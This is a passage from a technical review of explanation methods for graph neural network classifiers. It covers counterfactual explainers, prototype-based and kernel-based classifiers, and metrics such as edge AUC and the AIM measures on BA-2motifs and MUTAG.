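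This shows that the rules need absence to describe the classifier, but the classifier itself may use a shortcut. The published node and edge counts fit a dataset in which every base is a tree, as in BA-2motifs. Graphs with $n$ nodes then have a different number of edges in each class, and so a different average number of neighbours per node:

| Motifs | Edges | Average neighbours per node, for 35 to 45 nodes |
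|---|---|---|
| Neither | $n-1$ | 1.94 to 1.96 |
| Cycle | $n$ | 2 |
| House | $n+1$ | 2.04 to 2.06 |
| Both | $n+2$ | 2.09 to 2.11 |

The ranges do not overlap, so a classifier could separate all four classes by this average alone, without checking whether any motif is absent. An analyst can test for this shortcut with a counterfactual made by adding one edge to a graph with neither motif, so that the edge closes a loop of nine nodes instead of five. If the classifier then predicts "cycle", the five-node cycle that defines the class is not necessary for that prediction.

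### Counterfactual explainers on BA-2motifs

In September 2026, Villia and colleagues compared five published explainers for graph classification, none of which simply searches a dataset. CF² only deletes edges. D4Explainer, RSGG-CE and GIST use techniques from image generation to propose both additions and deletions. GCFExplainer looks for a few counterfactuals that serve many graphs. As a baseline, Villia and colleagues tried random combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until the class changed.

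The table gives the results on BA-2motifs. The last row is DR-CFGNN, the method from the June paper by Villia and colleagues. That paper reports the same figures for the other explainers. DR-CFGNN first uses an existing method to find an explanation subgraph and deletes edges from it. A second network, trained to predict missing edges, then suggests additions that suit the desired class.

| Method | Graphs with a counterfactual | Average edits | Edits that touch the motif | Minimality |
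|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 100% | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 4.3 | 45% | 0.55 |
| CF² | 79% | 5.06 | 59% | 0.38 |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.72 | 44% | 0.40 |
| RSGG-CE | 96% | 8.53 | 32% | 0.73 |
| GIST | 57% | 29.64 | 27% | 0.46 |
| DR-CFGNN, full version | 93% | 1.33 | 90% | 1 |

Minimality is the share of smaller sets of the same edits that leave the class unchanged. A value of 1 means that every edit was necessary. By this measure, most of the published explainers make many unnecessary changes. D4Explainer and GIST make more edits than a typical graph has edges.

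The baseline's results are the most informative about the classifier. Every graph changed class after a single edit, and 60% of these edits touched the motif. By comparison, 37% of the pairs of nodes in a BA-2motifs graph (110 of 300) include a motif node. The edits that change the class are therefore concentrated around the motif, but 40% are elsewhere. We would expect this if the classifier responds partly to the number of edges in the whole graph.

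Results were similar on a variant with a third class, which Villia and colleagues created by removing one edge from the motif in a third of the graphs. One random edit was again always enough, and only 24% of the edits touched the motif. On another variant, with four motifs, 97% of CF²'s edits touched the motif, but CF² found counterfactuals for only 61% of the graphs.

Real molecules are harder. On BBBP, a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, random edits succeeded for 65% of the molecules within the time limit. GCFExplainer succeeded for all of them but needed 16.8 edits on average, in molecules with about 25 bonds. DR-CFGNN succeeded for 81% with three edits. These figures do not measure whether the edited molecules could exist.

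### Explanation or adversarial example

The smallest edit that changes a graph's predicted class may produce an adversarial example, a risk that CoGE was designed to avoid. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only has to receive a different class, correct or not. People can still learn something about the classifier from an adversarial example, but they may mistake it for a fact about houses or molecules.

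The results for CF² show that this happens on BA-2motifs. Deleting edges can turn a house into a cycle, but not a cycle into a house. If half of the test graphs have cycles, CF² would reach only 50% by succeeding on every house graph. It reached 79%, so for at least 58% of the cycle graphs, the classifier must have predicted "house" after the deletions even though the graph contained no house.

Some explainers are also unstable, proposing very different edits for nearly identical graphs. In their June paper, Villia and colleagues made small random changes to the graphs, usually to a single edge or node, that left the predictions unchanged. They then measured the overlap between the edits each method proposed before and after the change, dividing the number of edits in both sets by the number in either. On BA-2motifs, the overlap was 0.92 for DR-CFGNN but only 0.047 for RSGG-CE.

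In *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (2025), Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues compared counterfactual explainers with methods designed to attack classifiers. They first tried to reproduce the published results of five explainers and mostly succeeded. However, when they removed the edges marked by CF², the share of predictions that changed varied from 0.58 to 0.90, depending on the classifier's performance and how the data was prepared.

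They then compared CF² with an attack called Nettack on a task where the classifier labels individual nodes. To make the comparison fair, they allowed Nettack only to delete edges within three steps of the node. When the methods could delete only a few edges, Nettack changed more predictions than CF². The score counts changed predictions, which are what an attack aims for, so it does not separate explanations from attacks, and Nettack's higher score does not make it a better explainer.

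For graph classification, Mohammadi and colleagues compared GCFExplainer with Meta Attack on Mutagenicity. GCFExplainer's counterfactuals were close to more of the molecules and required smaller changes. But GCFExplainer was built to find a few counterfactuals that cover many molecules, whereas Meta Attack aims to degrade a classifier as a whole, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the smallest edit to a single molecule is an explanation or an adversarial quirk.

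Anyone can check the class of an edited BA-2motifs graph by looking for the house motif, but checking an edited molecule would require making the compound and running the Ames assay. A graph found in a dataset already has a recorded label. Abrate and Bonchi's dataset search requires this label to match the classifier's prediction, so it cannot return an adversarial example unless the label is wrong.

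### Counterfactual evidence among real nodes

Bonchi later returned to searching real data as a co-author of *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The method searches for pairs of nodes that are very similar but that a GNN classifies differently. It compares each node together with its surroundings, up to as many steps away as the GNN has layers, so it in effect compares small graphs.

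To measure similarity, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly mix each node's features with those of its neighbours:

$$x_v^{(l+1)}=\alpha\,x_v^{(l)}+\frac{1-\alpha}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}\cos\big(x_v^{(l)},x_u^{(l)}\big)\,x_u^{(l)}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of its own vector a node keeps, and neighbours with similar features count for more. The method then compares nodes by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The calculation resembles message passing but uses none of the classifier's trained weights, so the classifier's predictions do not affect which nodes count as similar.

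For example, in a dataset of bank customers in Germany, the classifier approved a loan for one customer. An edited counterfactual changed this decision by hiding three of the customer's four links to others. The search instead returned another real customer, with similar features and surroundings, whom the classifier had rejected. An auditor looking for discrimination can use such a pair directly, because it shows that the classifier treated two similar people differently.

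These pairs are real but not necessarily typical. On two citation networks, the classifier was much less accurate on the most similar pairs than on the test nodes overall. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the pairs lie near the boundary between classes, where mistakes are common. Their search, unlike Abrate and Bonchi's dataset search, does not require the classifier to predict the counterpart's label correctly, so the counterpart may itself be misclassified.

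They also used the pairs to look for racial bias in classifiers that predict bail decisions for a network of 18,876 defendants. For each defendant, they found the ten most similar defendants with the opposite prediction, and scored each of the first defendant's features by the share of those ten who lacked it. With an ordinary GNN, being white had the highest score, 0.55. With a GNN designed to be fair, it scored 0.48 and ranked sixth.

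Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in bias, but the evidence is weak. If half of all defendants lack a feature, even randomly chosen counterparts would give it a score of about 0.5. The difference between 0.55 and 0.48 therefore cannot show how much either network relies on race unless the scores are compared with the feature's frequency, or with scores from equally similar defendants who received the same prediction.

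## Classifiers that decide by comparing with stored examples

CoGE, MatchExplainer and the search for counterfactual graphs all compare graphs after a classifier has made its decision. The classifier itself never makes these comparisons, so they can highlight a difference that did not affect the decision. Some graph classifiers make the comparison part of the decision. They store examples or prototypes, measure how similar a new graph is to each one, and calculate the class from those similarities.

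### A weighted vote of similar graphs

The simplest design keeps an ordinary GNN and replaces only its classifier head. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) trains a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), a standard GNN that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, and then discards its head. To classify a new graph, GraphNNK retrieves the 50 training graphs with the nearest embeddings and finds the mixture of them that best reproduces the new graph. Each training graph's vote is weighted by its share of the mixture.

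Let $k_i$ be the similarity between the new graph and neighbour $i$, and $K_{ij}$ the similarity between neighbours $i$ and $j$, where identical embeddings have a similarity of 1. GraphNNK chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$1-2\sum_i\theta_i k_i+\sum_{i,j}\theta_i\theta_j K_{ij}\quad\text{where every }\theta_i\ge 0$$

The middle term favours neighbours that are similar to the new graph, and the last term penalizes neighbours that are similar to one another. Each neighbour's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The probability of a class is the total share of the neighbours with that label.

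Suppose a new molecule has three neighbours, A, B and C. A is mutagenic, while B and C are harmless. B and C are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.4 to A.

| Neighbour | Label | Similarity to the new molecule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mutagenic | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| B | Harmless | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| C | Harmless | 0.5 | 0 |

GraphNNK classifies the molecule as mutagenic, with a probability of 2/3, because near-duplicates cannot outvote a single, more similar graph. A majority vote would have classified it as harmless, as would a vote weighted by similarity, by 1.1 to 0.8. C gets no weight because the mixture of A and B is already more similar to C (0.57) than the new molecule is (0.5), so adding some of C would make the match worse.

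The weights show exactly how much each training graph contributed to the answer, and the list can include graphs of both classes. But it consists of whole graphs, so a viewer still has to work out which parts matter. The weights also don't show why the GNN placed these graphs close together.

Bolević and colleagues tested GraphNNK on NCI1, a set of compounds labelled by whether they are active against lung cancer cells. With the network saved at its best validation result, GraphNNK's accuracy at epoch 90 was 0.8273, compared with 0.7786 for the ordinary classifier. With the network from the end of training, GraphNNK generally did worse than the ordinary one. They conclude that the method depends heavily on the quality of the embeddings. The only feature they gave each atom was its number of neighbours, so the network could not distinguish carbon from nitrogen, and the molecules it treats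 as similar are similar only in shape.

GraphNNK's weights explain its own decisions, not those of the classifier whose head it replaced. The two classifiers' accuracies at epoch 90 differ by 4.87 percentage points, so the classifiers must disagree on at least that share of the test molecules. Swapping an existing classifier's head for GraphNNK and reading off the neighbours therefore doesn't show why the original classifier made a decision. GraphNNK is still an option for someone who is free to choose a new classifier.

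### Prototypes for each class

With GraphNNK, the list of voters changes from one graph to the next. A prototype classifier instead uses the same short list for every graph. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, give each class five prototypes. Each is a vector as long as a graph embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. The similarity between a prototype $p$ and a graph embedding $h_G$ is

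$$\mathrm{sim}(p,h_G)=\log\frac{\lVert p-h_G\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-h_G\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.0001$, squared distances of 0, 1 and 9 give similarities of about 9.2, 0.69 and 0.11. The final layer multiplies each similarity by a trained weight and adds the results to get a score for each class. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. With two classes and one prototype for each, at squared distances of 0.25 and 1 from the graph, these initial weights would give scores of 1.61 and 0.69, which softmax turns into probabilities of 71% and 29%.

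ProtGNN's training loss has three terms besides the classification error. The first pulls each graph towards the nearest prototype of its own class, the second pushes it away from prototypes of other classes, and the third penalizes prototypes of the same class that are too similar to each other.

Each prototype is a vector, which people cannot read, so ProtGNN regularly replaces it with the nearest embedding of a real subgraph from the training graphs of the same class. Trying every subgraph would take too long, so a tree search removes outer nodes step by step, focuses on removals that bring the embedding closer to the prototype, and stops at about five nodes. That size suits the five-node house, but a nitro group has only three atoms, so a prototype that contains one will usually include some of its surroundings too.

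An extended version, ProtGNN+, also finds the part of the new graph that is most similar to each prototype. A small network gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, and ProtGNN+ compares the weighted subgraph with the prototype. The user then sees a marked part of the new graph beside a piece of a training graph.

Zhang and colleagues found that using prototypes lowered accuracy only slightly. On MUTAG, a GIN reached 93.3%, ProtGNN 90.7% and ProtGNN+ 91.7%. MUTAG has 188 molecules, so each test set had about 19, and these gaps amount to less than one molecule per run. Training took longer with prototypes. On BBBP, an ordinary network took 178 seconds, ProtGNN 506 and ProtGNN+ 633.

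The paper describes the explanations as "always faithful" because they take part in the computation. Every class score is indeed a weighted sum of similarities to the prototypes, but the subgraph a user sees may not represent the prototype vector used in the calculation. ProtGNN replaces the prototypes only every 50 epochs and keeps training them in between, so if training stops early, the vectors may have moved away from the subgraphs shown.

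The basic version also compares the embedding of a whole graph with that of a subgraph. If the network pools by adding up node embeddings, the embedding of a 25-node graph can be far from that of a five-node house it contains, because the other 20 nodes add to the sum. A high or low similarity to a prototype therefore doesn't establish whether the graph contains it.

### Comparing only part of the graph

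Seo, Kim and Park (2023) argue in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* that comparing whole graphs leads to poor prototypes. In their example of a mutagenic molecule, ProtGNN's prototypes contained many carbon rings but no nitro group. Their classifier, PGIB, first selects a subgraph $G_S$ and compares only that subgraph with the prototypes.

To select it, a small network gives each node a probability. With that probability the node keeps its embedding, and otherwise PGIB replaces the embedding with random noise. Pooling the result gives the subgraph's embedding. The training objective is to minimize

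$$-I(Y,G_S)+\beta\,I(G,G_S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the balance. The first term favours subgraphs that are informative about the label, and the second penalizes them for carrying information about the rest of the graph. A carbon ring that is equally common in both classes adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label. The objective can therefore filter out shared background, which MatchExplainer's same-class matching cannot do.

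PGIB starts with seven prototypes per class. If two prototypes have nearly the same similarities to all the training subgraphs, PGIB merges them by deleting one and adding its weight to the other's. Like ProtGNN, it replaces each remaining prototype with the embedding of a real training subgraph.

The better of two versions of PGIB averaged 78.25% accuracy on NCI1 over ten runs, compared with 75.04% for a GIN and 74.13% for ProtGNN. On MUTAG it averaged 85.5%, compared with 80.5% for both of the others, but the standard deviations there were between 5 and 9 percentage points.

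PGIB's final layer receives the subgraph's embedding $z_S$ as well as its similarity $r_m$ to each prototype $m$. The score for class $c$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\sum_m\omega_{mc}\,r_m+u_c\cdot z_S$$

where $\omega$ and $u$ are trained weights. The second term does not involve the prototypes at all. If training puts most of the useful information there, PGIB decides much as an ordinary classifier does, and the prototypes on display explain little. An analyst can check this for any graph by calculating the two terms separately.

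### Prototypes extracted after training

Prototypes can be derived from a classifier after training instead of being built into it. PAGE, a method by Shin and colleagues for explaining a whole class, takes the graphs that a trained network assigns to the class and groups their embeddings into two clusters. It then selects the three graphs closest to the centre of each cluster as prototypes.

PAGE then looks for a pattern that the three graphs share. It scores every set of three nodes, one from each graph, by multiplying their embeddings element by element and adding up the products, with some rescaling. It starts from a high-scoring set and repeatedly adds the best-scoring set of neighbours, growing a matching subgraph in all three graphs at once. After five such searches, it runs the classifier on the subgraphs and returns the one to which the classifier assigns the highest probability for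 the class.

Shin and colleagues compared PAGE with XGNN, which builds a new graph edge by edge to raise the probability of a class. They measured accuracy by dividing the number of correctly recovered nodes and edges by the total number in the prototype or the ground-truth motif. PAGE scored 0.91 and XGNN 0.69 on Mutagenicity, which they call MUTAG. On BA-house, an artificial dataset of graphs with complete or incomplete houses, PAGE scored 0.52 and XGNN 0.25. BA-house is easier than BA-2motifs in one respect, because each node's features show whether it belongs to the base or to the motif.

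PAGE leaves the classifier and its accuracy unchanged, and it can explain a network that someone else trained. But its prototypes have no role in the decision, so their faithfulness needs a separate test. Shin and colleagues trained networks on partly corrupted labels and checked whether the class probability of PAGE's prototype rose with the network's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.73 on BA-house and 0.44 on Mutagenicity. A good network therefore tends to classify the prototype as a member of the class, but it could still rely on something else when it classifies a complete graph.

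### Small graphs as filters

Graph kernel networks store graphs instead of vectors. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) describes the design these networks share. The network learns a set of small graphs $H_1,\dots,H_m$, called filters. It compares the neighbourhood $G_v$ of every node $v$ with every filter using a graph kernel $K(G_v,H_i)$, combines each filter's scores over all the nodes, and calculates the class from the totals. A viewer can look at a filter directly, without searching the training data for a subgraph that resembles it. But the filters are learned, so they may not occur in any real graph.

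Two such networks, KerGNN and GKNN, train their filters differently. KerGNN allows fractional edges, which makes ordinary gradient descent possible. GKNN uses whole edges and can work with kernels that gradient descent cannot handle, but it needs a slower random search.

KerGNN uses the random walk kernel, which counts the walks two graphs share. A walk is a route along the edges that may visit a node more than once. If all nodes have the same features, every walk in one graph matches every walk of the same length in the other. A house has 12 one-step walks, two for each of its six edges, and a five-node cycle has 10. With the cycle as the filter, a house scores $12\times10=120$ and a cycle only $10\times10=100$.

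The filter that looks like a cycle thus gives its higher score to the house. The final layer can still separate the classes, since any consistent difference in score is enough. But a viewer might assume that the network uses this filter to detect cycles, when here it only measures how many edges a neighbourhood has.

### Removing the prototypes

If prototypes explain a class, removing the most important ones should change the classifier's predictions, and keeping only those should preserve the predictions. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*. They ranked the prototypes by how much their weights differ between the classes, then blanked out either the final layer's inputs from the top-ranked prototypes or all its other inputs. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the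 true class, in percentage points, when half of the prototypes count as important.

| Dataset | Classifier | Test accuracy | Fall without the important half | Fall with only the important half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | ProtGNN | 99.6% | 7.67 | 12.27 |
| BA-2motifs | PGIB | 54.0% | −0.17 | 1.12 |
| BA-2motifs | GraphOracle | 100% | 26.62 | 0.14 |
| Mutagenicity | ProtGNN | 80.4% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
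| Mutagenicity | PGIB | 75.0% | 4.10 | 14.26 |
| Mutagenicity | GraphOracle | 76.1% | 20.91 | 0.00 |

GraphOracle, Liu and colleagues' own classifier, collects subgraphs from the training data by random walks and classifies a graph by its similarity to each of them. A term in its training loss makes each subgraph clear evidence for one class.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB do not generalise across a class and are not faithful explanations of it. The results for ProtGNN on Mutagenicity suggest a more specific problem, which is that its prototypes probably duplicate one another. Its final layer receives only similarities to prototypes, so its decisions must depend on them, yet removing either half of the prototypes changes almost nothing. Each half is probably enough to reach the same answer. If so, a prototype shown to a user does contribute to the final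 layer's sum, but the classifier would have made the same decision without it.

For PGIB, keeping only the important prototypes does more harm on Mutagenicity than removing them. On HIN, a set of contact networks from a hospital, performance falls by 31.53 points when only the important prototypes are kept and by 0.40 points when they are removed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the subgraph embedding that PGIB passes directly to its final layer. The results suggest that much of the decision bypasses the prototypes. PGIB's figures for BA-2motifs mean little because its accuracy there is 54% on two equal classes, so it has learned almost nothing that prototypes could explain.

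The comparison favours GraphOracle because its loss encourages it to concentrate on a few class-specific subgraphs, and the test gives higher scores for doing so. GraphOracle was also somewhat less accurate on Mutagenicity than an ordinary GIN, which reached 81.9%.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the top prototypes for MUTAG. They count it as a mistake that PGIB associates the nitro group with non-mutagenic molecules. But MUTAG comes from a study of nitro compounds, so a non-mutagenic prototype with a nitro group could be accurate.

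### Agreement with known motifs

Proszewska and Siddharth propose ten measures of explanation quality, which they call AIM. Two of them compare explanations with ground-truth motifs. A1 concerns the explanation of a single graph. If $M$ is the set of nodes that a method marks and $E$ the set of nodes in the motif,

$$\mathrm{A1}=\frac{|M\cap E|}{|M\cup E|}$$

In BA-2motifs, five of each graph's 25 nodes belong to the motif. An explanation that marks exactly those five nodes scores 1, and one that marks the whole graph scores 0.2.

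A2 concerns the graphs that a classifier has stored. For each of the $k$ known motifs $E_j$, it takes the closest stored graph $H_i$ by graph edit distance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{A2}=1-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\min_i d_{\mathrm{GED}}(H_i,E_j)$$

A2 does not measure whether the classifier uses the stored graph or links it to the right class. An ordinary GIN stores no graphs, so it has no A2 score.

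| Classifier | BA-2motifs, A1 | BA-2motifs, A2 | MUTAG, A1 | MUTAG, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN with an explainer | 0.51 | – | 0.78 | – |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| xGKN | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On BA-2motifs, a method that marked the whole motif and ten other nodes would score 0.33, and one that marked the motif and five other nodes would score 0.5. ProtGNN classified every test graph correctly, but its explanations overlapped less with the motifs than those of a GIN not designed to be interpretable. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that adding interpretable components does not guarantee good explanations. This conclusion holds only to the extent that the known motifs are the correct explanations. For example, a classifier that counts edges could score badly even with a faithful explanation.

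A1 also depends on the explainer, the separate method that Proszewska and Siddharth paired with each classifier to get a marked part. For the GIN they used integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the input goes from blank to its actual value. For the kernel networks they developed SHAPExplainer, which divides the class score among the filters and passes each filter's share back to the nodes that produced it. On BA-2motifs, none of the four explainers they tried on ProtGNN scored above 0.33, so its low score is probably not due to a poor pairing. On MUTAG, however, pairing ProtGNN with GNNExplainer would have raised its score from 0.65 to 0.76, close to the GIN's 0.78.

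Each classifier's score uses the cut-off between marked and unmarked nodes that gave the highest A1, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. Moving KerGNN's cut-off by one step lowered its score on BA-2motifs from 0.33 to 0.26.

Another AIM test changes the stored graphs at random and measures how much the explanations of individual graphs change. If a classifier relies on its stored graphs, the explanations should change a lot, but they changed little. Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that the classifiers may not use the stored graphs much. In a kernel network with identical node features, very different filters can also have the same effect, because only the number of walks in them matters.

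They then revised KerGNN into a network called xGKN. Its kernel counts only walks that start at the central node, so that each score belongs to that node. xGKN also rescales the node features, so that no filter gets high scores just because its numbers are large. It replaces the plain sum over nodes with a measure of how unevenly the scores are spread. The final prediction usually needs only one layer, which makes each filter's influence easier to trace.

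On BA-2motifs, xGKN raised A1 from KerGNN's 0.33 to 0.50, matching the GIN, and kept 100% classification accuracy. On BAMultiShapes, a harder artificial dataset with several kinds of motif, A1 rose from 0.10 to 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the GIN. These gains depend on SHAPExplainer. With three other explainers, xGKN scored between 0.10 and 0.16 on BA-2motifs, less than marking the entire graph would score.

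## Testing whether the highlighted part is the known motif

AIM's A1 compares the part of the graph a method highlights with the ground-truth motif, and most published tests of graph explanations make the same comparison but score it differently. The comparison tests an explanation only if the classifier uses the motif and a method cannot find the motif without examining the classifier. BA-2motifs and MUTAG often fail both conditions. BA-2motifs poses a further problem for explanations by comparison because its two classes differ by a single edge.

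### From a ranking to a score

The analyst first trains a classifier and checks its accuracy, since a network that has not learned the task cannot be expected to use the motif. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) compare twelve explanation methods on eight types of network. They discard any network whose training accuracy is below 95%, and explain only graphs that the remaining networks classify correctly. Two of the eight types fell below this threshold on three of the four graph classification datasets.

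The explanation method then gives every edge $e$ of the target a score $s_e$, and the analyst ranks the edges. Let $M$ be the set of motif edges, $B$ the set of all other edges, and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked edges. Then

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{|T_k\cap M|}{k},\qquad \text{recall at }k=\frac{|T_k\cap M|}{|M|}$$

Precision is the share of marked edges that belong to the motif, and recall is the share of motif edges that the method marked. The two are equal when $k$, the number of marked edges, equals the number of motif edges. Faber and colleagues report this value as the explanation accuracy on CYCLIQ.

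Edge AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge outranks a randomly chosen other edge, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|M|\,|B|}\sum_{e\in M}\sum_{b\in B}\Big(\mathbb 1[s_e>s_b]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[s_e=s_b]\Big)$$

A typical house graph in BA-2motifs has 26 edges, six of them in the house. With random rankings, precision at 6 averages 6/26, or 0.23, and AUC averages 0.5. Suppose a method puts the house's edges in positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 and 14. Four of the top six edges are house edges, so precision and recall at 6 are both 4/6, or 0.67. A random ranking would do at least this well in only about 1.3% of graphs. There are 6 × 20 = 120 pairs of a house edge and another edge, and the house edge ranks lower in 14 of them, so the AUC is 106/120, or 0.88.

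The same ranking errors lower AUC less in larger graphs. If ten wrong edges outrank all six motif edges, precision at 6 is zero, but the AUC is 0.50 in a graph with 20 other edges and 0.98 in a graph with 500. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found such a gap when scoring GNNExplainer on two older benchmarks. In BA-Shapes, 80 houses are attached to one large graph, and the network classifies each node by its position in a house. In Tree-Cycles, six-node cycles are attached to a tree. The second column of scores below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

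| Nodes explained | AUC | Precision-recall area | Recall, 6 edges marked | Recall, 20 edges marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Himmelhuber and colleagues also object to setting $k$ to the size of the motif, because someone who needs an explanation does not know that size in advance. The last two columns show how much the results depend on this choice.

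Longa and colleagues exclude any explanation whose highest and lowest weights differ by less than 0.001, because it contains little information. CoGE can leave all weights equal when the two classes' motifs have similar embeddings, so this filter would drop those graphs from the average instead of counting them as failures.

### Turning node weights into edge scores

*Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* scores each edge by adding the importance weights of its two end nodes. This ranks the edges perfectly when all five house nodes are equally important and the base nodes are unimportant. But it can also rank wrong edges highly, because an edge between a very important node and an irrelevant one scores as much as an edge between two moderately important nodes. Taking the smaller of the two values instead of the sum would avoid this, but it would also ignore any edge with one unmarked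 end.

Longa and colleagues convert in the opposite direction. They give each node the average score of its edges and calculate the AUC over nodes. Their results would therefore not be comparable with CoGE's, even on the same graphs.

### What counts as correct on MUTAG

The larger MUTAG dataset, also called Mutagenicity, contains 4,337 molecules, and the usual ground truth is their nitro (NO₂) and amino (NH₂) groups. Researchers restrict the molecules they test because some mutagenic molecules have neither group and some harmless molecules have at least one.

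*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the 1,768 molecules whose label matches the presence or absence of certain groups known to cause mutations. This removes the 59% of the dataset made up of mutagenic molecules with none of the groups and harmless molecules with at least one. The paper's description of the dataset lists five groups: amino, nitro, aliphatic halide (a halogen on a carbon outside an aromatic ring), nitroso (a nitrogen double-bonded to an oxygen) and azo-type (two nitrogens joined by a double bond). Its summary table lists only the first two, so a method that marks an azo group would be correct only by the longer list.

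Precision also depends on which bonds count as part of a group. A nitro group has two bonds between nitrogen and oxygen, and a third bond joins it to the rest of the molecule. If a method marks exactly these three bonds, its precision is 1 when the ground truth includes the third bond and 0.67 when it does not.

Harmless molecules in the restricted set contain none of the listed groups, so they have no ground-truth motif. The test can show whether a method finds the reason for "mutagenic", but it cannot evaluate explanations of "harmless", which are half of the task for a method that explains by comparing classes.

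Agarwal and colleagues measure the overlap between marked and ground-truth atoms in the same way as A1. If a molecule has several valid explanations, they use the one with the largest overlap. Of the eight methods they tested on MUTAG, only GradCAM, which traces the prediction back through the network's last layer, scored clearly higher than random marking (0.085 versus 0.044). GNNExplainer scored 0.031, which is lower than random marking.

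These scores are low partly because every method had to mark a quarter of the atoms. The molecules average 29 atoms, so a method marks about seven. Even if these include a whole nitro group, the overlap is only 3/7, or 0.43. Random marking would average about 0.085 on such a molecule. The reported 0.044 is about half that, perhaps because the average includes harmless molecules, for which any marked atom is an error.

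### Scores on the two benchmarks

In 2020, Luo and colleagues reported an edge AUC of 0.926 on BA-2motifs and 0.873 on MUTAG for their explainer. When Chen and colleagues ran the same explainer in 2025, it scored 0.672 and 0.533, and its scores stayed below the original ones even with their substitute classifier.

A ranking with an AUC of 0.533 is barely better than a random one. Since the method is nominally the same, the difference must come from the trained classifiers, the choice of test graphs, the settings or random variation between runs. A new method can therefore beat a rerun of an old one without beating the old one's published result.

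How well explanations match the motif also depends on the type of network. In the experiments of Longa and colleagues, explanations of a graph convolutional network matched the motif best on average, and explanations of GIN matched it worst. They suggest that explanation methods may suit graph convolutional networks better because researchers developed most of the methods on them. The AIM scores from 2026 come from GIN and from classifiers with built-in comparisons, and they measure overlap between nodes. The best of these scores on BA-2motifs, 0.51, therefore does not mean that explanations have become worse since 2020.

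CoGE has no published motif score on either benchmark.

### When one edge is the whole difference

The crossbar alone is a correct and complete answer to the question "why is this a house graph and not a cycle graph?" But the benchmark counts all six edges of the house as the ground truth, so an explanation that marks only the crossbar has a recall of 1/6.

The table shows how different explanations of a house graph would score if all marked edges shared the top score and the unmarked edges followed in random order.

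| Marked edges | Recall of the marked edges | Precision at 6 | Edge AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole house | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House without the crossbar | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Roof triangle, including the crossbar | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Crossbar | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| None | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The most troubling result is in the second row, where the explanation marks the house without its crossbar. This leaves a five-node cycle, which is the motif of the other class. The explanation omits the only edge that distinguishes the two classes, yet its AUC is 0.92, while the explanation that marks only that edge gets 0.58.

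For a cycle graph, the correct contrast is a missing edge. A method that highlights part of the target graph cannot mark an edge the graph doesn't have, and if the method marks nothing, its recall is zero.

CoGE partly avoids this penalty because it scores nodes. Suppose it gives importance 1 to the two ends of the crossbar and 0 to every other node, and that the house connects to the base at another node. After conversion to edge scores, the crossbar scores 2, the other four house edges that touch its ends score 1, and all remaining edges score 0. Five of the six house edges then score higher than every base edge, so the AUC is 0.92. This explanation expresses the same contrast as marking only the crossbar, and the large gain comes only from converting node scores to edge scores. Longa and colleagues convert edge scores to node scores instead, and marking only the crossbar would then give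 a node AUC of 0.70.

A fairer score would accept several answers, as Agarwal and colleagues do for molecules. If both the house and its crossbar count as valid explanations, a method that highlights either one exactly gets a full score. The results would still need to be checked against the classifier, because if the network responds to the total number of edges, the crossbar matters no more than an edge in the base, and neither the house nor the crossbar explains the decision.

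### Inferring a class from an absent motif

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised several objections to ground-truth motifs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarizes their objections. One is that a classifier with two classes needs to recognize only one of the motifs. It can predict "cycle" by default and "house" when it finds evidence of a house. Nothing in a cycle graph then causes the prediction, so no method can find the cycle by studying how the classifier made it.

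A perfectly faithful method would score badly in this case. Its precision could be 1 on house graphs, but on cycle graphs it would be no better than chance (5/25, or 0.20). If the classes are the same size, its average precision would then be 0.60, and a method that finds loops without regard to the classifier could score higher.

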